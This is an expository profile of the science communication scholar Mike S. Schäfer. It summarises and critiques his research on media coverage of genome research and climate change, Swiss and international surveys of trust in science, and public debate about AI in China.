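# Mike S. Schäfer: career and research of a science communication scholar

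## Education, Berlin and Hamburg: genome research and climate change in the news (1996–2013)

Mike S. Schäfer is Professor of Science Communication at the University of Zurich, where he directs the Center for Higher Education and Science Studies (CHESS). He studies how the media present science and technology and how the public responds. His main topics have been human genome research, climate change and, since about 2019, artificial intelligence.

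### Science communication and how to measure it

Science communication is all public communication about science, by researchers, universities, journalists and others. The term also refers to the field that studies it. Researchers in the field study who gets to speak about science in public, what they say and how audiences interpret it. Most people never meet a geneticist or a climate modeler, so they learn about such work mainly from the media. The politicians who decide on research funding follow the same media.

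Much of Schäfer's early work deals with medialization, an idea that the German sociologist Peter Weingart did most to shape. It holds that the media give science growing attention and that scientists adapt to the media, hoping that good coverage will win them public support. Its account of the past begins in the 1980s, when many people in science policy thought that citizens distrusted science because they knew too little about it, and that journalists should therefore pass on scientific knowledge as faithfully as they could (the "deficit model"). Since then, according to this account, journalists have moved closer to their audiences and examine science on the public's behalf.

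Schäfer (2008), in *Medialisierung der Wissenschaft?*, complained that nobody had said precisely what this change consists of, and he split it into three claims that a researcher can check. Coverage of science grows. It takes in more speakers and arguments from outside science. And it becomes more critical and more controversial. (Many authors write "mediatization", often for something far wider. Rödder and Schäfer (2010) noted that most of the literature stretches that word to cover all media, down to mobile phones and computer games.)

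To check such claims, researchers use content analysis, the systematic coding of many texts by fixed rules. In manual content analysis, people read each article and record the claims they find using numbers from a codebook. In a codebook that Schäfer used, kept online by Freie Universität Berlin, 301 stands for the claim that stem cell or neutrino research is promising, and 305 for the claim that it endangers humanity or could lead to biological weapons. Manual coding is slow, but a human reader can record who made a claim and whether that person approved of the research.

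Software can handle far more text than manual coding. The simplest approach is to count the articles that contain certain search terms. A topic model instead starts without predefined categories and finds groups of words that tend to occur together in the same articles. "Summit", "treaty" and "emissions" might form one group, and "drought", "harvest" and "rain" another. The model treats each group as a topic and estimates how much of each article belongs to it. The researcher then reads the typical words and articles and names the topic. But the model may not distinguish an attack on a climate treaty from a defense of it, because both use much the same words. Schäfer's genome studies relied on manual coding, and his large climate study relied on search terms.

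### Genome research in the press

Schäfer studied sociology and communication at the universities of Leipzig and Vienna and at the National University of Ireland from 1996 to 2002. His University of Zurich CV lists a research post in cultural studies in Leipzig (2002–2004), a research exchange in the United States in 2004 and a research post in sociology at Freie Universität Berlin (2004–2010), where he earned his doctorate in 2007.

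His main collaborator in these years was the Berlin sociologist Jürgen Gerhards. Their project on the genome debate ran from August 2002 to December 2005, according to Freie Universität Berlin, and was funded by the German research ministry's program on the ethical, legal and social implications of molecular medicine. They chose the sequencing of the human genome because they had good reason to expect controversy. The field was new and had to be justified, and it was expensive enough to draw money away from other research. It could also lead to prenatal tests for hereditary disease and to insurers turning away people with genetic risks.

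Gerhards and Schäfer (2007), in *Hegemonie der Befürworter* ("Hegemony of the supporters"), analyzed every article on genome research printed from 1999 to 2001 in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* in Germany and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in the United States. There were 1,040 German and 868 US articles, nearly one a day in each country. Coders recorded whom the newspapers quoted ("standing"), whether each speaker approved of the research, and how the speaker interpreted it ("framing"). They coded framing with a list of 85 typical arguments, drawn up in a first, qualitative round of reading.

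The expected fight over genome research did not appear in the coverage. Scientists made up 56 percent of the quoted speakers in the German papers and 55 percent in the US papers, and most of them were bioscientists or natural scientists. Civil society, which included churches, campaign groups, patients' associations and artists, made up 6.7 percent in Germany and 3.4 percent in the US. Among speakers who took a position, half were in favor and 20 percent against in the German papers, compared with nearly three quarters in favor and 6 percent against in the US papers. Scientific and medical arguments outnumbered all others in both countries, and the promise of medical progress accounted for about a third of all arguments. Ethical and social arguments made up 26 percent in Germany and 16 percent in the US.

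Gerhards and Schäfer called this a hegemony because the same camp led on every measure: its speakers appeared most often, and its evaluation and framing of the research were the most common. Not everybody agreed, but the German papers seldom quoted the critics. Of the 33 civil society speakers who took a position, 70 percent opposed the research, as did 51 percent of the 45 social scientists and humanities scholars. By comparison, the papers quoted 208 bioscientists and natural scientists who took a position. Gerhards and Schäfer found the same pattern when they applied their method to France, Britain and Austria. A German-Irish comparison for the year 2000 by Schäfer and Patrick O'Mahony, *The 'Book of Life' in the Press* (O'Mahony and Schafer 2005), also fitted this pattern.

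They explain this mainly by what happened outside the newsrooms. They interviewed about 25 organizations and individuals in Germany and 30 in the US, and learned that the genome researchers strongly wanted publicity and had the means to get it. One German interviewee could not recall ever dropping an activity for lack of money. Journalists held back their own opinions, with nearly 60 percent of their statements neutral, compared with about 40 percent of statements by the people they quoted. A newspaper's political leaning made little difference. Three quarters of the articles stemmed from events that outsiders had staged for the public or the media.

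Gerhards and Schäfer admit that this evidence is circumstantial. The neutral tone is the weaker part of it, because the opinions journalists state are a poor measure of their influence. Choosing to call a geneticist rather than a bishop shapes an article at least as much as stating an opinion would, and in these data that choice counts toward the geneticist's standing. The staged events and the interviews are better evidence for their view.

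Whether a debate like this is bad depends on what public debate is for, and Gerhards and Schaefer (2009) distinguished two views. In the first, scientists should dominate media debates about science because they know the subject. The second holds that science should be discussed in a wider context, with people and arguments from outside it. The genome coverage comes close to the first ideal, so anyone who wanted a broad public discussion has reason to be disappointed.

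### The press and the internet

In the early 2000s many scholars hoped that the internet would provide that broader discussion, because a small group with a website can publish without an editor's permission. Gerhards and Schäfer tested this on the same topic in *Is the internet a better public sphere?* (2010). A national newspaper reaches far more people than a little-read blog, so for a fair comparison they used search engines, which also select content for a mass audience. They entered their keywords into three popular search engines in each country and took the top 30 results from each, since users rarely look further. After removing dead links from the 180 results, they had 144 websites. Coders then analysed these in the same way as the newspaper articles.

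The table sets the press figures for each country beside those for the websites.

| Debate on human genome research, in percent | German press | US press | German websites | US websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers who were bioscientists or natural scientists | 39.1 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 72.4 |
| Speakers from civil society | 6.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Positive, among speakers taking a position | 49.6 | 72.9 | 58.2 | 96.0 |
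| Negative, among speakers taking a position | 19.5 | 6.4 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Scientific or medical arguments | 57.1 | 68.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 |

Civil society was less well represented online than in print in both countries. Gerhards and Schäfer compared the overall spread of speakers using the Herfindahl index, the sum of all groups' squared shares, which approaches 1 when one group accounts for nearly all speakers. For both countries together, the index was 0.225 for newspapers and 0.346 for websites. The range of arguments was practically the same (0.161 and 0.163).

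They blame how search engines rank pages. Google's PageRank moved a page up when many other pages linked to it, especially when those pages were well linked. Ministries and large research institutes link to one another and rise together in the rankings, while a campaign group finds it harder to build such a network. Critical views were available online, but an average user who started from a search engine was unlikely to find them.

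The main result, that search engines did not open up this debate, seems well supported for both countries. The stronger claim, that the internet was even more one-sided than the press, depends heavily on the US websites, where only about 25 of the 87 speakers took a position. The 96 percent figure therefore represents about 24 people. On the German sites, the share of negative verdicts was even slightly higher than in the German papers.

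### Had science coverage become medialized?

The genome results only partly fit the theory of medialization. Coverage was heavy, as the theory predicts, but outsiders had little part in it and there was not much controversy. Schäfer took up the problem in his dissertation, which was published in 2007 as the book *Wissenschaft in den Medien* ("Science in the media"). He had noticed that researchers usually chose topics for case studies because the media had covered them intensively, so finding intensive coverage could not show whether science in general had become medialized.

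So he added a topic that he expected to get little attention. To choose it, he used the sociologist Stefan Böschen's distinction between fields with close ties to the outside world and fields with hardly any. Molecular biology draws on medicine, chemistry and computer science, and its results can be put to use quickly. Particle physicists rely on their own theories and study objects they produce artificially, and politicians or companies can do little with their findings. Schäfer compared stem cell research and human genome research with research on neutrinos, which are nearly massless particles. All three were part of German science at the same time and were about equally important within it.

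According to Zielmann's review of *Wissenschaft in den Medien*, Schäfer first collected just over 100 typical arguments from newspapers, position papers, press releases and internet forums. He then coded all coverage of the three topics in selected print media, nearly 4,000 articles over periods of seven to ten years, depending on the topic. Coverage ranged from one article every three weeks to almost one a day. Attention rose and fell in cycles, with no clear upward trend for any of the topics. The papers covered neutrino research in the traditional way, by explaining the science to lay readers. The term medialization fit the other two topics better, but mainly during certain peak phases.

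This considerably narrows the original idea, from a general trend in how society treats science to something that happens to some fields some of the time. But three topics in one country cannot show how many fields are affected, and a period of at most ten years is short for testing a theory about change since the 1980s. The lack of a long-term rise is therefore weaker evidence against medialization than the sharp contrast between the topics.

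### Climate change in 27 countries

In 2010 Schäfer moved to the University of Hamburg as a junior professor, a fixed-term post for researchers early in their careers. He also headed the research group "Media Constructions of Climate Change" at CliSAP, a large publicly funded cluster for climate research. He stayed until 2013, when the University of Zurich appointed him full professor.

Research on climate change in the media was growing fast then, but most studies covered one country, usually a rich one, and their counting methods differed. Schäfer and Inga Schlichting published a review of this literature in 2014. A year earlier, Schäfer had said in an article by Wagdy Sawahel for the news site SciDev.Net that scholarship "needs to take developing countries into account more". The group tried to do this with the best-known kind of comparison in the field, counting the same thing in many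 places.

Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer (2013), in *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, covered 37 newspapers in 27 countries from 1996 to 2010, among them Algeria, Brazil, China, India, Namibia, Papua New Guinea and Yemen. They measured issue attention, that is, how much of the news is about a given issue. The steps were these:

- A search string picked out every article that referred to climate change, even in passing. It looked for "climate" within five words of terms such as "change", "warming" or "catastrophe", for "greenhouse effect", and for phrases about rising global temperatures. Native speakers helped to develop and check the versions in other languages.
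- The team removed duplicates and irrelevant hits, partly by software and partly by hand, which left 152,125 articles.
- For each newspaper and month they divided the number of these articles by the number of all articles in the paper.

The division matters because newspapers differ so much in size. Fifty climate articles a month are a much larger share of a thin Bruneian daily than of a thick American one. In the two Australian papers, 0.34 percent of all articles referred to climate change in 1997–2000, compared with 3.61 percent in 2006–2009. Attention had grown more than tenfold, and a change in the size of the papers cannot explain it.

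Attention to climate change rose in every country. The average share of coverage across countries grew from 0.20 percent in 1997–2000 to 0.29 percent in 2001–2005 and 1.26 percent in 2006–2009. Most of the increase came in late 2006 and early 2007, around the time of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, the Stern report on the economics of climate change and the fourth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Coverage then stayed at the higher level until the end of 2009, with sharp peaks at UN climate conferences, above all the Copenhagen summit that December. The average over the whole period was about 0.6 percent. In Germany, France and the US, climate change received a clearly larger share than genome or stem cell research, topics that other scholars had accused the media of hyping.

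Australia led in attention over 1997–2009 with 1.42 percent, ahead of Indonesia (1.02) and the United Kingdom (0.99). Attention was much lower in Mexico (0.32) and India (0.28). It grew by a factor of 16 in Indonesia and about 3 in India.

Schmidt and colleagues compared these levels with what climate change meant for each country. One might expect newspapers to write more about it where the damage is greatest. Over all 27 countries that was hardly so. Only among the countries without emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol, mostly developing ones, did the more vulnerable have more coverage: about 1.5 times as much in 2001–2009 if one goes by projected damage. Emission targets made a difference of similar size. Countries on the protocol's list of states with targets averaged 0.91 percent in those years, the others 0.62. (The authors counted the US among the countries with targets, although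 it never ratified the protocol.)

Among the countries with targets, those that depended most on coal, oil and gas tended to have the most coverage of climate change. The researchers suspect this is because climate policy that threatens large industries draws more groups into the dispute, and journalists like disputes. A companion study of Australia, Germany and India had similar findings. UN conferences raised attention in all three countries, while extreme weather raised it only in Germany. In the European Journalism Observatory's *Climate Change Coverage* (2013), the three researchers concluded that politics drives the coverage more than weather or the output of climate science does.

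The evidence for the part about fossil fuels is thin. It comes from two charts of ten countries each, which leave out Russia as a special case, with good reason. The carbon intensity of the economy accounts for 38 percent of the variation in attention, and net fuel exports for 48 percent. But Australia lies far from the other countries in both charts, and without it the same published figures give roughly 6 percent for carbon intensity and 33 percent for fuel exports. The conflict explanation fits Australia very well, and Schmidt and colleagues describe the dispute there in convincing detail. As a general rule for rich countries, however, it rests mostly on the fuel export result, which depends largely on Australia and Canada. Schmidt and colleagues recommended that later studies examine several factors in combination.

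Four years later, *Media coverage of climate change* (2017) reported such a study, a regression on 113 newspapers in 41 countries for the year 2008. Countries with more effective government, measured by the quality of regulation, had more coverage, while national income did not help to explain the amount of coverage. In the earlier study, Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that newspapers in vulnerable countries cover climate change less than one would expect because they lack money and specialists. If income makes no difference, that explanation is somewhat less convincing, although a country's income is only a rough guide to the budgets of its leading papers.

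### What newspaper counts leave out

An article counted if it referred to climate change, whatever its main subject. The Australian 3.61 percent therefore includes pieces on elections or energy prices that mentioned the climate in a single sentence. The count also doesn't show who spoke in an article, or whether the article accepted or attacked the findings of climate science. The genome studies covered these kinds of questions for four newspapers and three years, but coding 152,125 articles in many languages by hand was not feasible.

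The choice of newspapers is a more serious problem for the country comparisons. Seventeen of the 27 countries have only one paper. Indonesia's second place depends entirely on the *Jakarta Post*, an English-language paper that hardly represents the Indonesian press, and the figure for Jordan comes from 101 articles in a paper that was not a daily. Schmidt and colleagues reply that papers with different politics in the same country showed very similar levels and trends, but they could check this only in the ten countries where they had two papers, and Indonesia was not one of them. They also concede that television may matter more than print in some places. These objections do not undermine the finding that coverage rose after 2006 in all 27 countries, but they do make it unreliable to rank countries that differ by a few tenths of a percent.

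Counting articles also measures only one side of medialization, the attention that the media pay to science. Another side is whether scientists adapt to the media, and Ivanova, Schäfer, Schlichting and Schmidt surveyed climate researchers in Germany about this in 2013.

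## The Zurich professorship: offices, public surveys and later climate research (from 2013)

In Zurich, Schäfer's research shifted increasingly from newspapers to their readers. His chair is at IKMZ, the university's Department of Communication and Media Research. Several of his best-known projects there are surveys that he runs or supports as part of a team. He has also held offices that gave him some influence over how Swiss researchers deal with the public.

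### Posts and honors

In 2015 he became director of CHESS, which the university had founded a year earlier. According to the University of Zurich, the center is meant to encourage self-reflection in higher education and science. Its members study universities as institutions, advise academic and political bodies, and train university leaders. The Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences leads the center in partnership with the business and economics faculty. CHESS also aims to shape debates on science policy through conferences, position papers and interviews.

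The table lists his main posts, with most of the dates taken from his University of Zurich CV.

| Years | Post | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| since 2013 | Full professor, IKMZ | Research and teaching on communication and media |
| since 2015 | Director, CHESS | Research and advice on universities and science |
| 2016–2018 | Member, National Research Council of the Swiss National Science Foundation | Judges applications for public research money |
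| 2018–2021 | President, AGORA committee of the same foundation | Promotes science communication |
| 2019–2021 | Chair, expert group of the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences | Assessed science communication in Switzerland |
| 2020–2025 | Head of department, IKMZ | See above |
| since 2020 | Elected member, acatech | Germany's national academy of science and engineering |
| since 2026 | Elected member, Berlin-Brandenburg Academy | Academy of sciences and humanities in Berlin |
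| January–February 2026 | Distinguished Fellow, Weizenbaum Institute, Berlin | Research on the digital society |

Older pages still list him as head of department, including *Bridging Science and Society*, Siemaszko's notes to a podcast episode. His shorter appointments include visiting professorships at Monash University and at Oxford's Reuters Institute in 2019.

He was at the Weizenbaum Institute from 19 January to 6 February 2026 and gave a public lecture there on 5 February. The German science news service idw's *Public Science Communication in the Networked Society* outlines the lecture's argument that power in science communication is shifting because influencers, citizens and AI systems now compete with institutions and journalists for visibility and authority.

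### The 2021 report on science in the Swiss public

The Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences asked the expert group to assess the state of science communication in Switzerland and say how to improve it. According to the Academies, the group had 16 members from different disciplines, organizations and language regions. They mainly reviewed existing research, then put draft chapters online for public comment and sent a second draft to four outside scholars.

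Some findings in *Science in the Swiss Public* (Schäfer, Füchslin and colleagues, 2021) are consistent with the theory of medialization. The share of science in Swiss news had risen over past decades, but was still only 1 to 3 percent. Universities had expanded and professionalized their public relations. Specialized science journalism, however, was in decline, with about 100 science journalists left in the country. The group judged news reports on science to be mostly accurate but vulnerable to influence from university and other press offices, which matters more when fewer journalists have time to check.

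They recommended that communication be accepted and credited as part of a scientist's job. Researchers should get training and, where necessary, social, psychological and legal support, since some face abuse when they speak in public. They should talk with the public where possible and try to understand other people's views. The group also wanted more research on science communication and permanent channels between science and politics. It proposed a new funding infrastructure for journalism and support for public broadcasting, traditional media houses and freelancers.

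Many of the authors would benefit if Switzerland followed this advice, since they included communication researchers, a radio journalist and a member of the association of science journalists. The decline of science journalism is still a good reason for the advice. But Schäfer and colleagues noted that analyses of trends over time were largely lacking, so it is hard to say which of the problems were getting worse and how quickly.

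### The Science Barometer

The Science Barometer Switzerland is one of the few sources of such trends. It is a representative survey of what people in Switzerland think of science and where they come across it. The University of Zurich has conducted it since 2016, normally every three years, with an additional round in 2020. Schäfer headed the 2025 round with Julia Metag of the University of Münster and Niels Mede of Wageningen University. The University of Zurich, the Swiss Academies, the ETH Board, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Gebert Rüf Foundation provided the funding (idw, 2025).

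In 2025, 60.0 percent of respondents had high or very high trust in science, 32.3 percent had medium trust and 7.6 percent had little or none, according to the brochure by Wissenschaftsbarometer Schweiz (2025). The high-trust share was within the range of the four earlier rounds (56.4 to 66.7 percent), while the low-trust share was slightly above its earlier range (4.3 to 6.4 percent). Schäfer said in the University of Zurich's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science* (2025) that Switzerland stood on "a robust foundation" as a knowledge society.

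I would not make much of the rise in distrust, a reader might say, and the brochure gives a reason for caution.

The team interviewed people by telephone in the earlier rounds, but in 2025 it invited people from the population registers and surveyed them mostly online. The registers provide a better sample. However, people may find it easier to admit distrust on a web form than to an interviewer, so the change of method alone could account for a difference of one or two percentage points.

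### Four audiences

An average of this kind hides large differences between people. Schäfer, Tobias Füchslin, Metag, Silje Kristiansen and Adrian Rauchfleisch therefore published an audience segmentation in 2018, which sorted the 1,051 respondents of the 2016 survey into groups with similar attitudes. Klinger, Metag and colleagues (2022), in *Are science communication audiences becoming more critical*, describe how it worked:

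- The researchers chose 20 variables. These covered knowledge (a quiz of 11 questions), interest and trust, hopes and reservations about science, and views on matters such as public funding.
- They ran a latent class analysis. This method assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers, and searches for the groups that make the observed answers most probable. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so they started it from 5,000 random sets of values.
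- To choose the number of groups, they used the Bayesian information criterion, *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*). Here *L* is the likelihood of the data under the model, *k* the number of quantities the model has to estimate and *n* the number of respondents. Lower values are better, so an extra group has to improve the fit enough to make up for the added complexity. They settled on four groups.
- The model gave each respondent a probability of belonging to each group, and the researchers assigned everyone to the most probable one.

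The table combines the shares and descriptions from Füchslin's *Do you know your audience* (2018) with details from the University of Zurich's *High Number of Science Enthusiasts in Switzerland*.

| Group | Share in 2016, in percent | Attitudes | Contact with science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciencephiles | 27.8 | High interest, knowledge and trust; great hopes for what science can solve | Many sources, above all the internet |
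| Critically Interested | 17.2 | Similar interest and knowledge, but less trust; want clear limits on research | Many sources, above all the internet |
| Passive Supporters | 41.5 | Moderate interest and trust; some ethical reservations | Little active searching |
| Disengaged | 13.4 | Little interest, lowest trust; neutral on public funding | Hardly any, apart from public radio and television |

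The sorting did not take media use into account, so the differences in the last column did not result from how the groups were defined. In practice, a university that puts its lectures online will mostly reach people who already like science, while public broadcasting reaches the Disengaged about as often as everyone else.

The groups still depend on the 20 questions and the decision to stop at four groups. The method also cannot show whether media use shapes attitudes or attitudes shape media use. Füchslin thought the typology could suit other countries with high public support for science and generous research budgets, but this inference rests on their similarity to Switzerland, and a survey in each country would have to confirm it. To learn more about the respondents, Koch, Saner and colleagues studied 41 of them in qualitative detail in *Space means Science, unless it’s about Star Wars*.

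People can also change groups over time, which a single survey cannot show. Klinger and colleagues compared the answers of 339 people in 2016 and 2019 and found that 45 percent had changed groups, about 26 percent to a more critical one and 19 percent to a more positive one. The researchers considered this consistent with a shift toward more critical views of science.

The evidence for such a shift is weaker than it looks. In each year, the model's assignments had an average estimated probability of about 88 percent of being correct. If its errors in the two years were independent, about one person in five would appear to have changed groups without changing their mind. Klinger and colleagues argue that their result is not an artifact of the method, since the probabilities were almost as high for people who moved as for those who stayed. But they also cite a Dutch study of climate attitudes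 in which more than a third of respondents changed groups within five weeks, and opinions seldom change that fast. The direction of the moves is also uncertain, because 36 percent of the panel were Sciencephiles, who could only move to a more critical group, while less than 9 percent were Disengaged, who could only move in the other direction.

By 2025 the Passive Supporters had grown to 48 percent and the Disengaged to 17 percent, while the two interested groups had shrunk from 45 percent to about a third. The new survey method may also have contributed to these changes. The German brochure now calls the Disengaged "Skeptische" (skeptics), which suggests more hostility than the 2018 descriptions, where they were mostly uninterested.

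Mede and Schäfer have also studied outright hostility to science, which they call science-related populism, the belief that ordinary people, not a corrupt academic elite, should decide what scientists investigate and what counts as true. In *Who supports science-related populism* (2022), Mede, Schäfer and colleagues measured it in the 2019 Barometer and found that only a minority of the Swiss held such attitudes, which tended to be stronger among people without a university education.

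### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

Most research on trust in science came from North America and Europe, so a much larger project surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries between November 2022 and August 2023. Viktoria Cologna of ETH Zurich and Mede, then at the University of Zurich, led the team of 241 researchers, as idw's *Vertrauen in Wissenschaftlerinnen und Wissenschaftler ist moderat hoch* reported. Schäfer is listed tenth, among eleven authors named before the others, who appear in alphabetical order.

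*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) measured trust with 12 questions about four qualities: competence, integrity, benevolence (whether scientists care about people's well-being) and openness to other views. The answers, on scales from 1 to 5, were combined into one index. The average was 3.62, between "neither high nor low" and "somewhat high", and no country had low trust overall. Scientists scored highest on competence (4.02) and lowest on openness (3.33). Of the respondents, 78 percent thought scientists qualified, but only 57 percent thought most scientists honest. Most of those who did not rate them as honest chose the midpoint of the scale.

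The results also count against the deficit model, in which distrust comes from a lack of knowledge. Trust was no higher in countries where pupils did better on the PISA science test, and a university education made very little difference. The researchers found a credible link between trust and political orientation in some countries, but not in most.

Cologna and colleagues conclude that there is no widespread lack of trust in scientists. This seems right for the countries as a whole, but the survey measured trust at one time and cannot show whether it has fallen. Comparing individual countries is harder. The statistical tests showed that the 12 questions belong together in the same way in every country (configural invariance). But a fair comparison of averages also requires that people with equal trust choose the same answers everywhere (scalar invariance), and the tests did not show this.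 A country could rank low simply because people there avoid the ends of the scale.

The samples also limit comparisons between countries. The survey was online, and respondents in countries such as India, Nigeria and Ethiopia had to answer in English or French, so educated people were probably overrepresented. Weighting by age, gender and education corrects only part of this. The smallest national sample had 312 people. *Vertrauen in die Wissenschaft weiterhin hoch* (University of Zurich, 2025) reported that Switzerland was in the lower middle of the ranking, but given these samples, that position is weak evidence of how the Swiss differ from people in countries with similar scores.

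### Climate change: audiences, themes and weather

*Global warming's five Germanys* (2017), by Metag, Füchslin and Schäfer, sorted Germans into five groups by their views on climate change and compared how the groups used media and looked for information. It followed a well-known American study, *Global warming's six Americas*. Counts of newspaper articles had shown how much the press wrote about climate change, but not who noticed the coverage, and the same amount may reach one group often and another hardly at all. The smaller number of German groups does not mean that Germans are less divided than Americans, since the number also depends on the questions and the researchers' choices. Klinger, Metag and Schäfer revisited the typology in 2022.

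In a second study of news coverage, *Climate change in news media across the globe*, Hase, Mahl and colleagues (2021), including Schäfer and Tobias Keller, used software to analyze the topics of 71,674 articles from ten countries in the Global North and South. Attention often rose around political and scientific events, and to some extent around societal ones. Much of the coverage dealt with what climate change means for society. In a Climate Matters post, *Comparing Coverage of Climate Change Across the Global North and South*, the researchers gave examples from India and Thailand, where newspapers often wrote about threatened homes and the spread of disease. They suggested that countries in the South may be better at showing how climate change affects everyone, while the North concentrates more on climate politics and science. That is plausible, but an analysis of articles cannot show whether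 readers find such stories more convincing.

The earlier count in 27 countries, by Schmidt and colleagues, showed mostly growth because it ended in 2010, soon after the peak around the Copenhagen summit. Hase and colleagues followed coverage from 2006 to 2018 and found considerable attention but no further increase. According to Climate Matters' *Addressing Misconceptions About News Media Coverage of Climate Change*, coverage in the US and Germany was lower from 2010 to 2017 and rose again after 2018.

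Schäfer was also on the team for the third study, *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025), which related public opinion in the 68-country survey to extreme weather. Respondents had said how strongly they supported five climate policies and how much they thought climate change had worsened floods, heatwaves and other extreme weather in their country. The researchers then used a risk model to estimate the share of each country's population affected by seven types of extreme weather over the past few decades.

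Support depended heavily on the policy. Protecting forests and land had strong support from 82 percent of respondents, higher taxes on fossil fuels from 29 percent, and taxes on foods such as beef from 22 percent. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support climate policies. Exposure to extreme weather made no clear difference for five of the seven types studied. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but both links disappeared in additional checks.

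This suggests that extreme weather does not by itself increase support for climate policy, and that how people interpret it matters more. If so, the news media could play a role, since they can explain the connection to climate change or leave it out. But the survey cannot establish the direction of cause and effect. As Cologna and colleagues point out, people who already support climate policy may be more likely to blame climate change for a flood. The finding on exposure is also less certain than the number of respondents suggests. The researchers knew only how exposed each country was, not which respondents had lived through a flood or a fire, so they had just 65 countries to compare. In almost all of them, nearly the whole population had experienced heatwaves and heavy rain, so there was too little variation to detect an effect easily.

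## The turn to AI: how public debate pictures the technology (from 2019)

Schäfer had been publishing on artificial intelligence for more than two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an essay he co-wrote in 2020, he urged his discipline to study technologies such as AI much earlier. That year he also co-wrote a study of what Chinese readers could find about AI online. He then took part in a larger project comparing China with Germany and the United States.

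### Why communication research comes too late

In *Öffentliche Kommunikation in Zeiten künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Public communication in times of artificial intelligence"), Schäfer and Wessler (2020) criticize communication research for mostly dealing with the consequences of technologies that other people have built. Hartmut Wessler is a communication scholar at the University of Mannheim. The essay appeared in the German journal *Publizistik* and grew out of discussions in a circle that the media scholar Otfried Jarren started.

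By then, traditional media were losing their business models, new channels had multiplied, and people were choosing their own mix of sources. Many observers blamed particular technologies. They said social media shut users into echo chambers, ranking algorithms created filter bubbles, and automated accounts made some opinions look more common than they were. According to Schäfer and Wessler, communication scholars too often adopted such diagnoses from outsiders and then measured the effects. The scholars left out how the technology had come about, and few of them proposed rules for it.

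This hurts the discipline's standing, because others decide what the problems are, and a simplistic idea is hard to correct once it has spread. Schäfer and Wessler also see a deeper problem in studying only a technology's effects, because researchers then miss how developers build values into it, along with the logic of the institutions they work for. Measuring how a news feed affects its users, for example, will not show why the company chose to rank posts by clicks. Schäfer and Wessler admit that one could have made the same complaint about the printing press or the telegraph, but they consider it more urgent now because digital technologies spread faster and reach into almost every area of life.

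Theories of public communication had mostly dealt with social structures and culture, and the two authors want to add technology. Researchers should study the people around an innovation, from financiers and programmers to regulators and users. They should also follow the decisions about developing, testing and introducing it, and examine what the hardware and software allow people to do. For this, Schäfer and Wessler borrow from several fields:

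- Journalism researchers have observed newsrooms closely, mainly with qualitative methods. Some also study "pioneer communities", such as the maker movement, which try out new uses of technology before most people do.
- Scholars of science and technology have shown how social groups shape what a technology becomes (the "social construction of technology"). Reflective technology assessment applies similar ideas to technologies that are still emerging.
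- Supporters of "Values in Design" try to build desirable values into technologies from the start. Critical data studies examine how people produce and use data, and how they could do it better.

The diagnosis fits the filter bubble well, since the activist Eli Pariser popularized the term with a 2011 book. The remedy is harder to carry out because nobody knows early on which innovations will matter, and researchers need access to developers to study them.

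Vanessa Richter, who later worked with Schäfer on AI, ran into this problem. In *Negotiating the future of AI* (2026), she describes how non-disclosure agreements made it difficult to interview people in the American technology industry. One employee gave her polished answers about the company's "vision of AI everywhere". A colleague, whom she reached only through several introductions, said off the record that critics treated the industry's changing vocabulary of "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI as a running joke. Anyone reading only the company's public statements would have missed this second view. The episode supports Schäfer and Wessler's argument but also shows how much work their program requires for a single interview.

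### WeChat and the official view of AI in China

The Chinese government had announced plans to turn the country into a global AI power. In *Contested Chinese dreams of AI?*, first published online in 2020, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2022) examined whether writers on social media challenged the official account of the technology. They used 140,000 articles on AI from 2015 to 2018 to compare *People's Daily Online*, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, with the messaging and social media app WeChat. Jing Zeng worked in Schäfer's division in Zurich at the time, and Chung-hong Chan developed quantitative methods at the University of Mannheim.

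The researchers expected to find a counter-public on WeChat. In theories of the public sphere, a counter-public is a space people create for views that the dominant media leave out. Such a space would seem necessary in a country where the state largely controls the press.

They read some of the material closely and analyzed all of it with topic models:

- They removed very rare and very common words, then trained models with 10, 20 and up to 80 topics under seven different settings, 56 combinations in all. For each number of topics they kept the model whose topics were most coherent.
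- They grouped related topics into frames and added up the shares. If a model assigned 50 percent of an article to investment and 20 percent to start-ups, and both topics belonged to an economic frame, the article counted as 70 percent economic.
- To measure the tone, they divided the number of positive words in an article by the number of negative words plus one. An article with 30 positive and 9 negative words would score 3.

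The discussion of AI on WeChat was surprisingly similar to that in *People's Daily Online*. Government agencies and technology companies dominated it, and most of it was about AI's economic potential. The tone was strongly positive, with little critical debate. Zeng and colleagues' models showed no prevalent topic on social and ethical questions in *People's Daily Online*. They report this gap only for the official site, so WeChat probably had some discussion of this kind. Still, WeChat had hardly broadened the debate, much as search engines had failed to broaden the debate on genome research.

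The tone measure is crude. For an article without negative words, the score is the number of positive words, so longer articles score higher. This matters little for the overall result, which does not depend on small differences in tone.

Censorship is a bigger difficulty. Chinese platforms delete posts, and the authorities employ commentators to steer discussions. Censors may have removed some critical articles, and some people may not have dared to write any. Researchers can't tell from the surviving articles whether the writers agreed with the government or were being careful.

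But censorship is probably only part of the explanation. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* reports that Chinese media have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work. Such criticism can evidently get past the censors, at least when aimed at companies. It may also have become more common after 2018, in which case Zeng and colleagues studied the debate during an early, enthusiastic phase.

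The choice of texts matters at least as much, because it partly explains the dominance of industry and politics. The WeChat articles came from public accounts and mostly looked like news reports or long blog posts. Companies, media organizations and government agencies run many of these accounts, while ordinary users talk mainly in private chats and groups.

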